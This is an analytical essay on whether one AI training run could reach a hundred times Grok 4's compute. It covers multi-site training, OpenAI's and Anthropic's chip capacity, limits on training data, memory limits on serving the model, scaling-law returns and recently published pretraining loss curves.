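No existing site has enough chips to train a model with a hundred times Grok 4's compute in 90 days, so a developer would have to combine several sites. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of a large batch of text. Each site then calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each parameter. The sites combine their gradients and apply the same corrections to every copy before starting the next batch.

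The sites therefore have to exchange about as much data as the model contains, once per batch. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example of exactly the size in question, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP over about 100 days at 30% utilisation. The run uses 10 GW across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected in a ring by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre.

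The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, training takes about 1.8 million batches, so each batch can take at most 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wants the exchange to take less than a quarter of a second, which would make the run at most 5% longer.

Distance adds little delay, because light travels through 4,800 kilometres of fibre in 24 milliseconds. Sending the data takes much longer. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits, which a connection of 6 petabits per second can send in 0.19 seconds. With the delay from distance, the total is about 0.22 seconds.

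That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. With only MAREA's capacity, each exchange would take almost six seconds, longer than the computation itself. The run would take more than twice as long unless the sites could exchange data while they computed. A model with fewer total parameters would reduce the amount of data to exchange.

Cost would not stop a developer from building the faster network, which Epoch AI estimates at $410 million, compared with about $150 billion for the servers. But laying fibre across several states requires many permits, so a developer that wanted to combine its sites within months would largely have to use its existing connections. More sites also mean more equipment that can fail and interrupt the run.

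Developers have already trained across sites on a smaller scale. Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 in several nearby buildings, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. Nvidia tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans to connect its large AI data centres in different regions so that it can train across them. Going from two distant sites to 23 would be a big step but, judging by the calculation, mostly an engineering problem.

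Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Much of its compute goes into producing attempts at tasks, and copies of the model in different places can do this separately. They need to send back the attempts and receive updated parameters from time to time, which takes far less bandwidth than exchanging gradients every few seconds.

However, the chips do less arithmetic. For the Chinese models, Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining. A run that was mostly reinforcement learning might therefore need about twice as many chips to reach the same number of FLOP.

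### Could one run grow a hundredfold within months?

The usual argument against a hundredfold jump within months is that developers would first have to build the infrastructure, which takes about a year even at a fast site. On this view, the world has many more AI chips than any single training system uses, but not a hundred times as many.

The world does not have enough computing power for a hundredfold increase over the largest machines. About 40 million H100-equivalents should be running worldwide at the end of 2026, which is only 27 times as many as at Colossus 2. A hundredfold increase would be even harder to achieve starting from future machines. A hundred times a 5 GW training system would need 500 GW, about as much as the whole United States generates on average.

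But the argument fails if the comparison is with Grok 4, the largest known training run. In 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 80,000 H100-equivalents could match its training compute in 90 days. The world has about 500 times that many. A run a hundred times larger would need 8 million for 90 days, about a fifth of the total, and it is unclear whether any one developer could get them.

OpenAI probably has the best chance. In May, Epoch AI expected the company's computing capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026, from 1.74 million to roughly 7 million H100-equivalents. That figure is generous. Other forecasts gave OpenAI 5–6 GW by the end of the year. If they include power for cooling, this would be only 4–5 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of the Abilene site.

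Suppose that OpenAI starts a run in early January 2027 and finishes at the end of June. Compared with Grok 4, there are three gains to multiply:

- **Share:** The run gets all of Abilene, about 1 million H100-equivalents. This is 12.6 times as much as a 90-day run of Grok 4's size needs.
- **Pooling:** OpenAI adds the rest of its R&D machines at other sites. If half of the company's capacity is for R&D, the run now has 3.5 million H100-equivalents, which is another factor of about 3.5.
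- **Duration:** The run lasts 180 days instead of 90, for a factor of 2.

The product is about 87, so even this extreme plan falls slightly short of a hundredfold increase. The next table shows how the result changes with the number of machines.

| Machines used for the run | H100-equivalents | Multiple of Grok 4, 90 days | Multiple of Grok 4, 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Abilene | 1 million | 13 | 25 |
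| A fifth of OpenAI's total, as in AI 2027's forecast | 1.4 million | 17 | 35 |
| Half of the R&D machines | 1.75 million | 22 | 44 |
| All R&D machines | 3.5 million | 44 | 87 |
| Everything, including machines that serve customers | 7 million | 87 | 174 |

OpenAI could therefore grow a training run more than a hundredfold only by also using machines that now serve its customers. It would need a little over 4 million H100-equivalents for six months, or nearly 60% of its total compute.

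These multiples are also too high for a real run across many sites. At the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumed in its example, the 87-fold result would fall to about 65-fold, and exchanging gradients would take off a few more per cent. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would halve it. With half of the R&D machines, which seems about the most a company would give up for six months, the result is 33-fold in 8-bit and 16-fold in 16-bit.

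New machines could raise the total. If OpenAI's capacity kept growing fourfold a year and the company added its share of each new site to the run, the run would have about 1.4 times as many chips on average. All the R&D machines could then deliver around 90 times Grok 4's compute at 30% utilisation. OpenAI's capacity is uncertain enough that the true figure could reach a hundred, but the company would have to stop almost all its other research for half a year.

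The starting point matters at least as much. If some company has already done a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, as Nesov once estimated, every multiple in the table shrinks by a factor of 2.6. Even a six-month run using all of OpenAI's capacity would then fall well short of a hundredfold increase.

Anthropic, on the other hand, could fairly easily train a model with a hundred times the compute of most of its 2026 models. That run would use 10^28 FLOP, which would take about 800,000 H100-equivalents 180 days in 8-bit arithmetic. If the company's capacity also quadrupled in 2026, it has nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, and the run would take about a sixth of them, or a third in 16-bit arithmetic. The run would be very expensive, but Anthropic wouldn't have to wait for new buildings.

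More speculatively, developers might learn to use chips scattered around the world to improve one model, most likely through reinforcement learning. If an AI system became capable enough to work out how to do this, its developer might earn enough from the result to outbid other users for their machines. Even at a quarter of the usual utilisation, a hundredfold larger run of this kind would need about 32 million H100-equivalents for 90 days, or four-fifths of all those in operation. No known training run has come near that scale, and most of the chips' owners have contracts with customers who need them.

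## Whether there is enough data, and whether so large a model could be served

A developer with enough chips for a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's, would still need enough training data and customers who could afford the finished model. The data problem looks manageable. On Nesov's assumptions, the run would train on 200 trillion unique tokens two or three times, and experiments on small models suggest that this much repetition harms performance fairly little. Serving looks harder, because the model would probably be too large to run at normal speed on Blackwell racks or the first Rubin ones.

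### The best ratio of data to parameters

The standard formula for pretraining loss is the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to many small runs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain E as the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The middle term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the last term is the loss added by having too little data.

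Pretraining compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the lowest loss for a given budget was about 20 in the Chinchilla experiments, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and about 40 in Meta's measurements for Llama 3.1 405B, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

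Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens for each active parameter than dense models do. Their inactive parameters also store knowledge, so a developer can use fewer active ones and use the saved compute to train on more text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) tested this at five compute budgets. At every one, greater sparsity (the ratio of total to active parameters) raised the best number of total parameters, lowered the best number of active ones and reduced the loss.

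*Slowdown After 2028* takes the size of the effect from measurements in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). At a sparsity of 8, the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters is about three times that of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. At a sparsity of around 30, it is about six times the dense model's ratio. Multiplying Meta's 40 tokens per parameter by these factors gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

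### A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP

Nesov uses these ratios to size a model trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP at a sparsity of 30. With 240 tokens per active parameter, the compute formula gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and about 900 trillion tokens. He assumes that only 200 trillion unique tokens are available, perhaps half of them text, so the run would need 4.5 times as many tokens as are available.

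He splits the shortfall equally between repetition and model size. The square root of 4.5 is about 2.1, so the developer goes over the data 2.1 times and makes the model 2.1 times larger. The model then has 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion in total. The compute is unchanged, since 6 × 7.9 trillion × 420 trillion is 2 × 10^28.

The table applies the same rule to the three hundredfold targets.

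| Training compute | Sparsity | Tokens wanted | Passes over 200 trillion tokens | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 8 | 450 trillion | 1.5 | 5.6 trillion | 45 trillion |
| 10^28 FLOP | 30 | 630 trillion | 1.8 | 4.7 trillion | 140 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 8 | 1,000 trillion | 2.2 | 19 trillion | 150 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 30 | 1,400 trillion | 2.7 | 16 trillion | 470 trillion |
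| 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP | 8 | 1,600 trillion | 2.8 | 38 trillion | 310 trillion |
| 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP | 30 | 2,300 trillion | 3.4 | 32 trillion | 960 trillion |

Once the unique data has run out, model size under the rule grows much faster than the usual square root of compute. Another hundredfold increase in compute would mean about 3.2 times as many passes over the data and 32 times as many active parameters.

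The ratio of 240 is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from multiplying a measurement on one company's dataset by a factor from a different set of experiments, and it assumes the result holds at 500 times the compute. Some critics think the best ratio keeps rising with compute. If the whole increase from 20 to 40 reflected such a trend, the ratio for this run would be around 670, and the run would need 1,500 trillion tokens. But Meta also used different data, which could account for some or all of the difference.

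The ratio of tokens to active parameters could also be much lower. At the ratio of 60 in Nesov's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 450 trillion tokens.

Developers can also choose a lower sparsity when data is scarce. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has a sparsity of about 33, with 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion. Nesov thinks Chinese companies build such sparse models because they lack the compute to train and serve more active parameters. A company with plenty of compute and too little text has less reason to make its models so sparse.

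### What repeated text is worth

A 2023 study of repetition, which Nesov relies on, found that training on the same text up to four or five times was nearly as good as using new text. Further passes helped less, but still had some benefit at around 15.

Newer experiments mostly support this for small models. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on repeated text and calculated how much new text would have given the same loss. In the second pass, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. At up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes.

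Repetition can also do harm, because a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it. Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty for this to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × (passes − 1) × N / U

where U is the number of unique tokens and P is a fitted constant. Larger models and smaller datasets therefore make each extra pass more costly.

Lovelace and colleagues then tested their law against the Chinchilla law, using 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla law, the best choice was a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten passes over the data. Under their own law, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model predicted text clearly better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4 (lower is better). This matches Nesov's equal split almost exactly, since the model is about three times larger and makes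 about a third as many passes. In their two other tests, the best choice under their law involved more repetition than an equal split would.

Chai and Xiong recommend repeating the data more. In their fit, a developer short of data should keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters only slightly below its normal level, by covering most of the shortfall with extra passes. The model in Nesov's run would then have around 4 trillion active parameters and train for a little over four passes. Its loss might be similar, but it would be half the size and therefore much easier to serve.

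They also find that, for a fixed amount of data, more compute stops helping beyond a certain point. With a billion unique tokens, the predicted loss was lowest for a model with 297 million parameters trained on 5.6 passes through the data. Scaled up in proportion to 200 trillion tokens, that would be a dense model with about 60 trillion parameters, trained with 4 × 10^29 FLOP. That is eight times the Grok 4 target, but the estimate is extrapolated from a dataset 200,000 times smaller.

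The main reason to doubt that there is enough data is that mixture-of-experts models, which are sparse, tolerate less repetition of it than dense models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared dense and sparse models with the same number of active parameters and the same total amount of training. The small dense models could go over the data eight times with little damage, while the sparse models began to get worse at four passes and were worse than the dense ones by 32 passes. The damage depended on total parameters and grew with sparsity.

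This could matter a lot for Nesov's run. Chai and Xiong fitted a formula to dense models that puts the extra loss from repetition at 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is the number of extra passes times the number of parameters, divided by the number of unique tokens. Counting only the 7.9 trillion active parameters gives a loss too small for their experiments to detect. Counting all 240 trillion gives about 0.03, which is nearly 40 times as much and 14 times their detection threshold. Nobody has tested the formula near this size, so these figures mostly show how much the predicted loss depends on which parameters are counted.

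Two passes over the data may still be safe. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025), reusing data made mixture-of-experts models only slightly worse, and they still beat dense ones. But the 7-billion-parameter models in that study consistently got worse after more than two passes, and the run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP needs 2.2 to 2.7 passes. The largest model that Jha and colleagues trained had 8.5 billion parameters and a sparsity of 8.5, so results at a sparsity of 30 could be worse than any they saw.

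Developers can reduce the damage from repeating data. Lovelace and colleagues cut their overfitting penalty by about 70% with stronger weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero during training. Jha and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model, and their sparse models then beat dense ones even after 64 passes through the data. Nothing they tried, including dropout, made repeated data as good as the same amount of new data.

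Readers of *Slowdown After 2028* raised a different objection, that repeating a much larger dataset might help less than the 2023 study's small experiments suggest. The study used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, and a dataset of tens of trillions may already contain the same ideas many times in different words. The usual reply is that some things appear only a few times even in a huge dataset, and a model can still learn those better by training on the data again.

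### Where more data could come from

Nesov's 200 trillion tokens would be five times the largest dataset that *Slowdown After 2028* lists, the 40 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion if it counts only text that others have already collected, or as high as 3,000 trillion if it includes private data.

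Much of the web is not worth training on. The filtering used to build FineWeb, a widely used web dataset, removes about 85% of the starting text. The same filtering would leave 75 trillion of Epoch AI's 500 trillion tokens, somewhat less than the roughly 100 trillion tokens of text Nesov assumes. A developer could filter less strictly instead of repeating the best text many times. Jha and colleagues found that one pass over raw web text gave better results than 32 passes over a heavily filtered version, although they expect something in between to work best.

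Video and images could add about as much data as the web's text. Epoch AI estimated that the internet had about 10 trillion seconds of video and perhaps 10 trillion images. At 22 tokens for each image or second of video, that is roughly 400 trillion tokens, and audio might add another 50–100 trillion. With high estimates throughout and ten passes over the data, the total could reach 20,000 trillion, far more than any run in the table needs. It is much less clear how much training on video would improve a model's writing, coding or reasoning. If it mainly improved the model's understanding of video, it would use compute without making up for the shortage of text.

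Synthetic data, which AI models produce themselves, is more promising where a computer can check the answers. A developer can have a model write many programs, run tests on them and train only on those that pass. For general text, Epoch AI roughly estimated how much compute producing the data would take. It assumed that letting a model reason step by step takes ten times as much compute per answer and raises the quality to that of a model trained with ten times as much compute. Under that assumption, producing the data takes about as much compute as training the next model on it, so the total roughly doubles.

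Epoch AI said in 2024 that relying on synthetic data to supply enough training text was very speculative. Without reliable checks, a model trained largely on the output of other models can stagnate or get worse, a problem known as model collapse. Developers have used synthetic data successfully in mathematics and coding, but that is weaker evidence that it could replace hundreds of trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

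Users could also supply a lot of data. If a billion people each exchanged 1,000 tokens a day with a chatbot, that would come to 365 trillion tokens a year. Much of it would be repetitive or written by the chatbot, and privacy rules would prevent developers from using some of it. Long coding sessions are probably more useful, since they often show whether the program worked.

A developer can also put more of the compute into reinforcement learning, so a shortage of text doesn't prevent a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, though it may reduce the benefit.

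### Memory limits on serving

A chip has to read the model's weights from memory every time it produces a token. It processes requests from many users at once, and in a mixture-of-experts model these go to different experts, so a busy system reads nearly all the weights on each pass. The memory also holds a cache of intermediate results for the earlier text in each conversation. The amount and speed of the memory therefore limit how large a model can be and still answer at a given pace.

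Nesov sets the pace at 80 tokens per second. For a rack of 72 Blackwell chips (the GB200 version), the calculation goes as follows:

1. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory holds 24 gigabytes and delivers 1 terabyte per second, so reading all of it takes 24 milliseconds. The stacks work in parallel, so reading the whole rack takes equally long.
2. The rack has about 14 terabytes of memory. If half of it holds weights, at 4 bits per parameter, there is room for nearly 14 trillion parameters.
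3. With speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens and checks them together, each pass yields about three tokens. At 80 tokens per second, a pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds.
4. A larger model can be spread over several racks, which process each request in turn. Reading the weights takes 12 milliseconds per rack. Reading the cache takes about 12 milliseconds in total, because each rack reads only the part for the requests it is handling at that moment.

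Two racks need 36 milliseconds and three would need 48, so the limit is two racks, or about 27 trillion parameters.

A Rubin rack has 1.5 times as much memory as a Blackwell rack and reads it 2.75 times as fast. Reading all of it takes about 13 milliseconds, so four racks can process a request in about 33 milliseconds. Together, the four racks hold 83 trillion parameters, three times the Blackwell limit.

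| System | Memory per rack | Time to read all memory | Racks in sequence | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion parameters |
| Rubin | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion parameters |
| Rubin Ultra in Nvidia's larger Kyber racks | 110 TB | 12–13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion parameters |

At a sparsity of 8, the model trained with 10^28 FLOP would have 45 trillion parameters and could run on Rubin racks. The model trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would have 150 trillion parameters and would need Kyber racks, which Nesov expects to be available in sufficient numbers in 2028. At a sparsity of 30, this larger model would have 470 trillion parameters, slightly too many for Kyber racks. If the Kyber racks were delayed, the developer could lower the sparsity to about 4 to fit the model on Rubin racks, though this would reduce its quality somewhat.

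These limits leave out network and arithmetic delays, so real systems would be slower. Storing weights in 8 bits would halve the largest model size. A developer could serve a larger model by accepting slower answers or by spreading the experts over many racks. DeepSeek has spread experts this way with an earlier model, but Nesov doubts that it would work well for the very largest models.

Hardware is improving faster for serving than for training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

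The price per token depends mostly on the number of active parameters. Nesov calculates that a model with 7.9 trillion active parameters would cost about 3.3 times as much to run on Rubin as one with 1.3 trillion would on Blackwell. By the same calculation, the hundredfold model, with 16–19 trillion, would cost seven or eight times as much as the Blackwell model. Customers might pay that for valuable work, but most would probably choose a smaller model.

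### Whether models have grown again

Serving costs have already caused models to shrink once. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion in 2023. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the leading models by then had far fewer than GPT-4, with around 200 billion in OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

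Erdil inferred the relative sizes of OpenAI's models from their prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o produced 100–150 tokens per second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate version. A model as large as GPT-4 could hardly have been as fast and cheap as GPT-4o on the chips of the time.

The main cause was probably the surge in demand after ChatGPT. When a company spends heavily on serving a model, it can save money by training a smaller one on more text than the best ratio implies. Developers also trained small models to imitate large ones, a method called distillation. And they wanted fast models for reasoning, because a reasoning model may produce ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees.

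Erdil expected the shrinking to stop and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. The evidence since then is mixed. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reports the research firm Omdia's estimate that frontier models' parameter counts have grown only about 5% a year since 2021.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated larger model sizes by testing how many obscure facts the models knew. A model has to store such facts in its parameters, so Li fitted a curve to the results from 93 open-weight models of known size and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. The estimates were about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and about 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5, each uncertain by a factor of around three in either direction.

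The method is sensitive to small choices. An earlier version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence removed ambiguous questions, corrected the scoring, and got about 1.5 trillion. They saw this mainly as a sign that the method was unreliable, though they thought the basic idea was sound. Li's revised version still puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, far below its estimate for Opus 4.6, probably because the newer model declines to answer more often.

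The largest models of 2026 have therefore probably returned to GPT-4's size, and may be two or three times larger. Even if they have 4.7 trillion parameters, a model trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would be 32 times as large, at 150 trillion. Erdil guessed that for most customers, models of 1–10 trillion parameters with more time to reason would beat models of 100 trillion.

Scarce data makes it difficult to solve the serving problem by training a smaller model for longer. If the developer kept the model to 5 trillion active parameters, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would process about 1,700 trillion tokens, which is more than eight passes over Nesov's 200 trillion. The developer could instead train the large model, use it mainly inside the company, and sell smaller models distilled from it.

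## What each step up in compute has bought

A developer will pay for a hundredfold larger run only if it expects a much better model. The best-known scaling law predicts a modest gain from each threefold to fivefold increase in compute, and a substantial gain after several such increases. But that law covers only pretraining, and between 2023 and late 2025 OpenAI made most of its progress through reinforcement learning. Some of that progress came from a very fast rise in reinforcement learning compute, which developers cannot keep up for long.

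### A hundred times the compute for half the reducible loss

In the Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss is everything except the fixed term E. The 2022 experiments put the exponent for parameters (α) at 0.34 and the exponent for tokens (β) at 0.28. A hundredfold rise in compute pays for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, so the calculation is short:

1. The parameter term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.2.
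2. The data term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.28, or 1.9.
3. The reducible loss as a whole falls by a factor of about 2.

If the developer always picks the best model size for its budget, the general rule is

reducible loss ∝ compute^(−0.154)

where the exponent is αβ / (α + β). The table applies it to steps of different sizes.

| Increase in compute | Cut in reducible loss | Steps needed for 100× |
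|---|---|---|
| 3× | 16% | 4.2 |
| 4× | 19% | 3.3 |
| 5× | 22% | 2.9 |
| 10× | 30% | 2 |
| 100× | 51% | 1 |

Each generation cuts the reducible loss by 16–22% from the previous one, so it is fair to call a single step incremental. Three or four such steps halve the reducible loss, and the next halving takes another hundredfold increase in compute.

The change in total loss looks even smaller. For the Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which 1.69 is irreducible. A hundred times the compute would lower it to 1.81. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A fall from 1.94 to 1.81 therefore means that the geometric mean of this probability rises from about 14% to 16%.

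Even a small improvement from a hundredfold increase in compute can matter a lot over a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 5% of its attempts. If its error rate per step halves, it finishes 22%, and if the rate halves again, 47%. This example only illustrates how a smooth improvement in prediction can look sudden in practice, since nobody has shown that errors per step fall in proportion to the reducible loss. On many benchmarks, scores stay low for a while, then rise steeply and level off near the top.

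If developers have to repeat data, a hundredfold run would reduce the loss by somewhat less than the formula predicts.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI tried a larger step with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the increase in pretraining compute at about tenfold, which by the scaling law should cut the reducible loss by 30%. The model predicted text better than GPT-4o, but it was weaker than OpenAI's smaller reasoning models on many mathematics, science and coding tasks, and OpenAI soon retired it.

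One interpretation is that scaling up pretraining had stopped producing large improvements. Developers had expected another leap like the one to GPT-4, but a tenfold increase in compute did not produce it. On this view, the scaling law may still hold, but further reductions in loss no longer help users much, perhaps because the models had already learned from the most useful text.

A second interpretation is that the comparison was unfair because the smaller models had received reasoning training and GPT-4.5 had not. At the time, reasoning training produced large gains for little compute. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining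 compute. By the scaling law, 10% more pretraining would have cut the reducible loss by only 1.5%.

The model was also expensive to serve, so it could disappoint as a product without disappointing as a piece of research.

Later evidence favours the second reading and suggests that serving costs also mattered. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 scores about the same as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, on OpenAI's own chart of pretraining loss. So OpenAI returned to a base model of roughly that quality once it could add reasoning training and serve the result. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI would have had little reason to return to a lower loss if it were worthless.

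Meanwhile, OpenAI mostly stopped improving its base models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone. It also reports that OpenAI had problems with pretraining and has since fixed them.

### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's loss figures on 22 November 2026 as part of a proposal for common safety limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) describes training a language model as training a compressor, and Pachocki thinks that progress in compression explains most of the progress in AI. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its internal source code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen 2026) gives the main figures, and the third column of the table converts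 them to the average probability of the correct next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | New abilities, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

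Pachocki recalls that soon after OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects equally important abilities to emerge at a loss of 0.68–0.70, but does not know which ones. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted the earlier abilities from the loss either. The table therefore supports the idea that modest falls in loss can bring important new abilities, but a developer could not use it to predict which abilities a given increase in compute would bring.

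The loss has fallen very unevenly. It barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, then dropped quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the points on the chart, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

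Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the levels are not directly comparable.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that METR should have treated this as the default hypothesis. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed the problems, it could apply all of that research and use the much larger machines it had acquired in the meantime. If this is right,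 the loss could have fallen as it did without AI speeding up the research.

The long-run average fits this account fairly well. Between GPT-4's release and November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.15, or 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice the rate before the break and a quarter of the rate after it. Anthropic's steadier curve fits too, if Anthropic had no such backlog. But Anthropic's loss may also have sped up, and a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain that.

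Part of the acceleration could also come from the way OpenAI measured it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, since newer models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some reason to doubt that this matters much. Its results for 19 open-weight models were nearly the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other data.

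OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. The new one has a larger vocabulary, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the chart would understate progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and exaggerate the later acceleration. OpenAI also concedes that its test set is small. These problems could change the ratio of seven quite a lot, but they probably don't explain the whole drop in 2026, because all the recent models presumably use similar tokenizers.

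OpenAI published no FLOP totals with its curve, so none of this establishes how much compute it added. The scaling law can convert a fall in loss into a rise in effective compute, but the conversion requires the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. The next table shows the conversion for four assumed values, using the Chinchilla exponent.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Rise in effective compute from GPT-4 (0.91) to 0.76 | Further rise needed to reach 0.69 | Loss after a hundredfold rise from 0.76 |
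|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | 2× | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 6× | 3× | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 19× | 8× | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 74× | 42× | 0.68 |

The first row is a limiting case, because no model could predict code perfectly. The other rows still differ more than tenfold in how much effective compute the recent progress required. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI assumes, they alone would have raised effective compute 58-fold since GPT-4, enough to account for every row but the last. The curve therefore fits a small increase in OpenAI's training compute almost as well as a large one. The exponent is also uncertain, because it comes from older models trained on different text.

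The table also suggests that the 2026 pace will be hard to keep up. Another fall of 0.156 in a single year would take nearly 400 times as much effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.5, and about 15 times as much if it is 0.3. If OpenAI keeps up this pace through 2027, either the irreducible loss is low or the company's researchers have found something considerably better than the methods behind the Chinchilla law.

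### What pretraining loss leaves out

A model can become far more capable with almost no change in its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. If these are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier, where the best models have been gaining about 16.6 points a year.

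Kaplan describes the same pattern more generally. As Techkoll reports, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, by ECI and other measures, but barely changed loss. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

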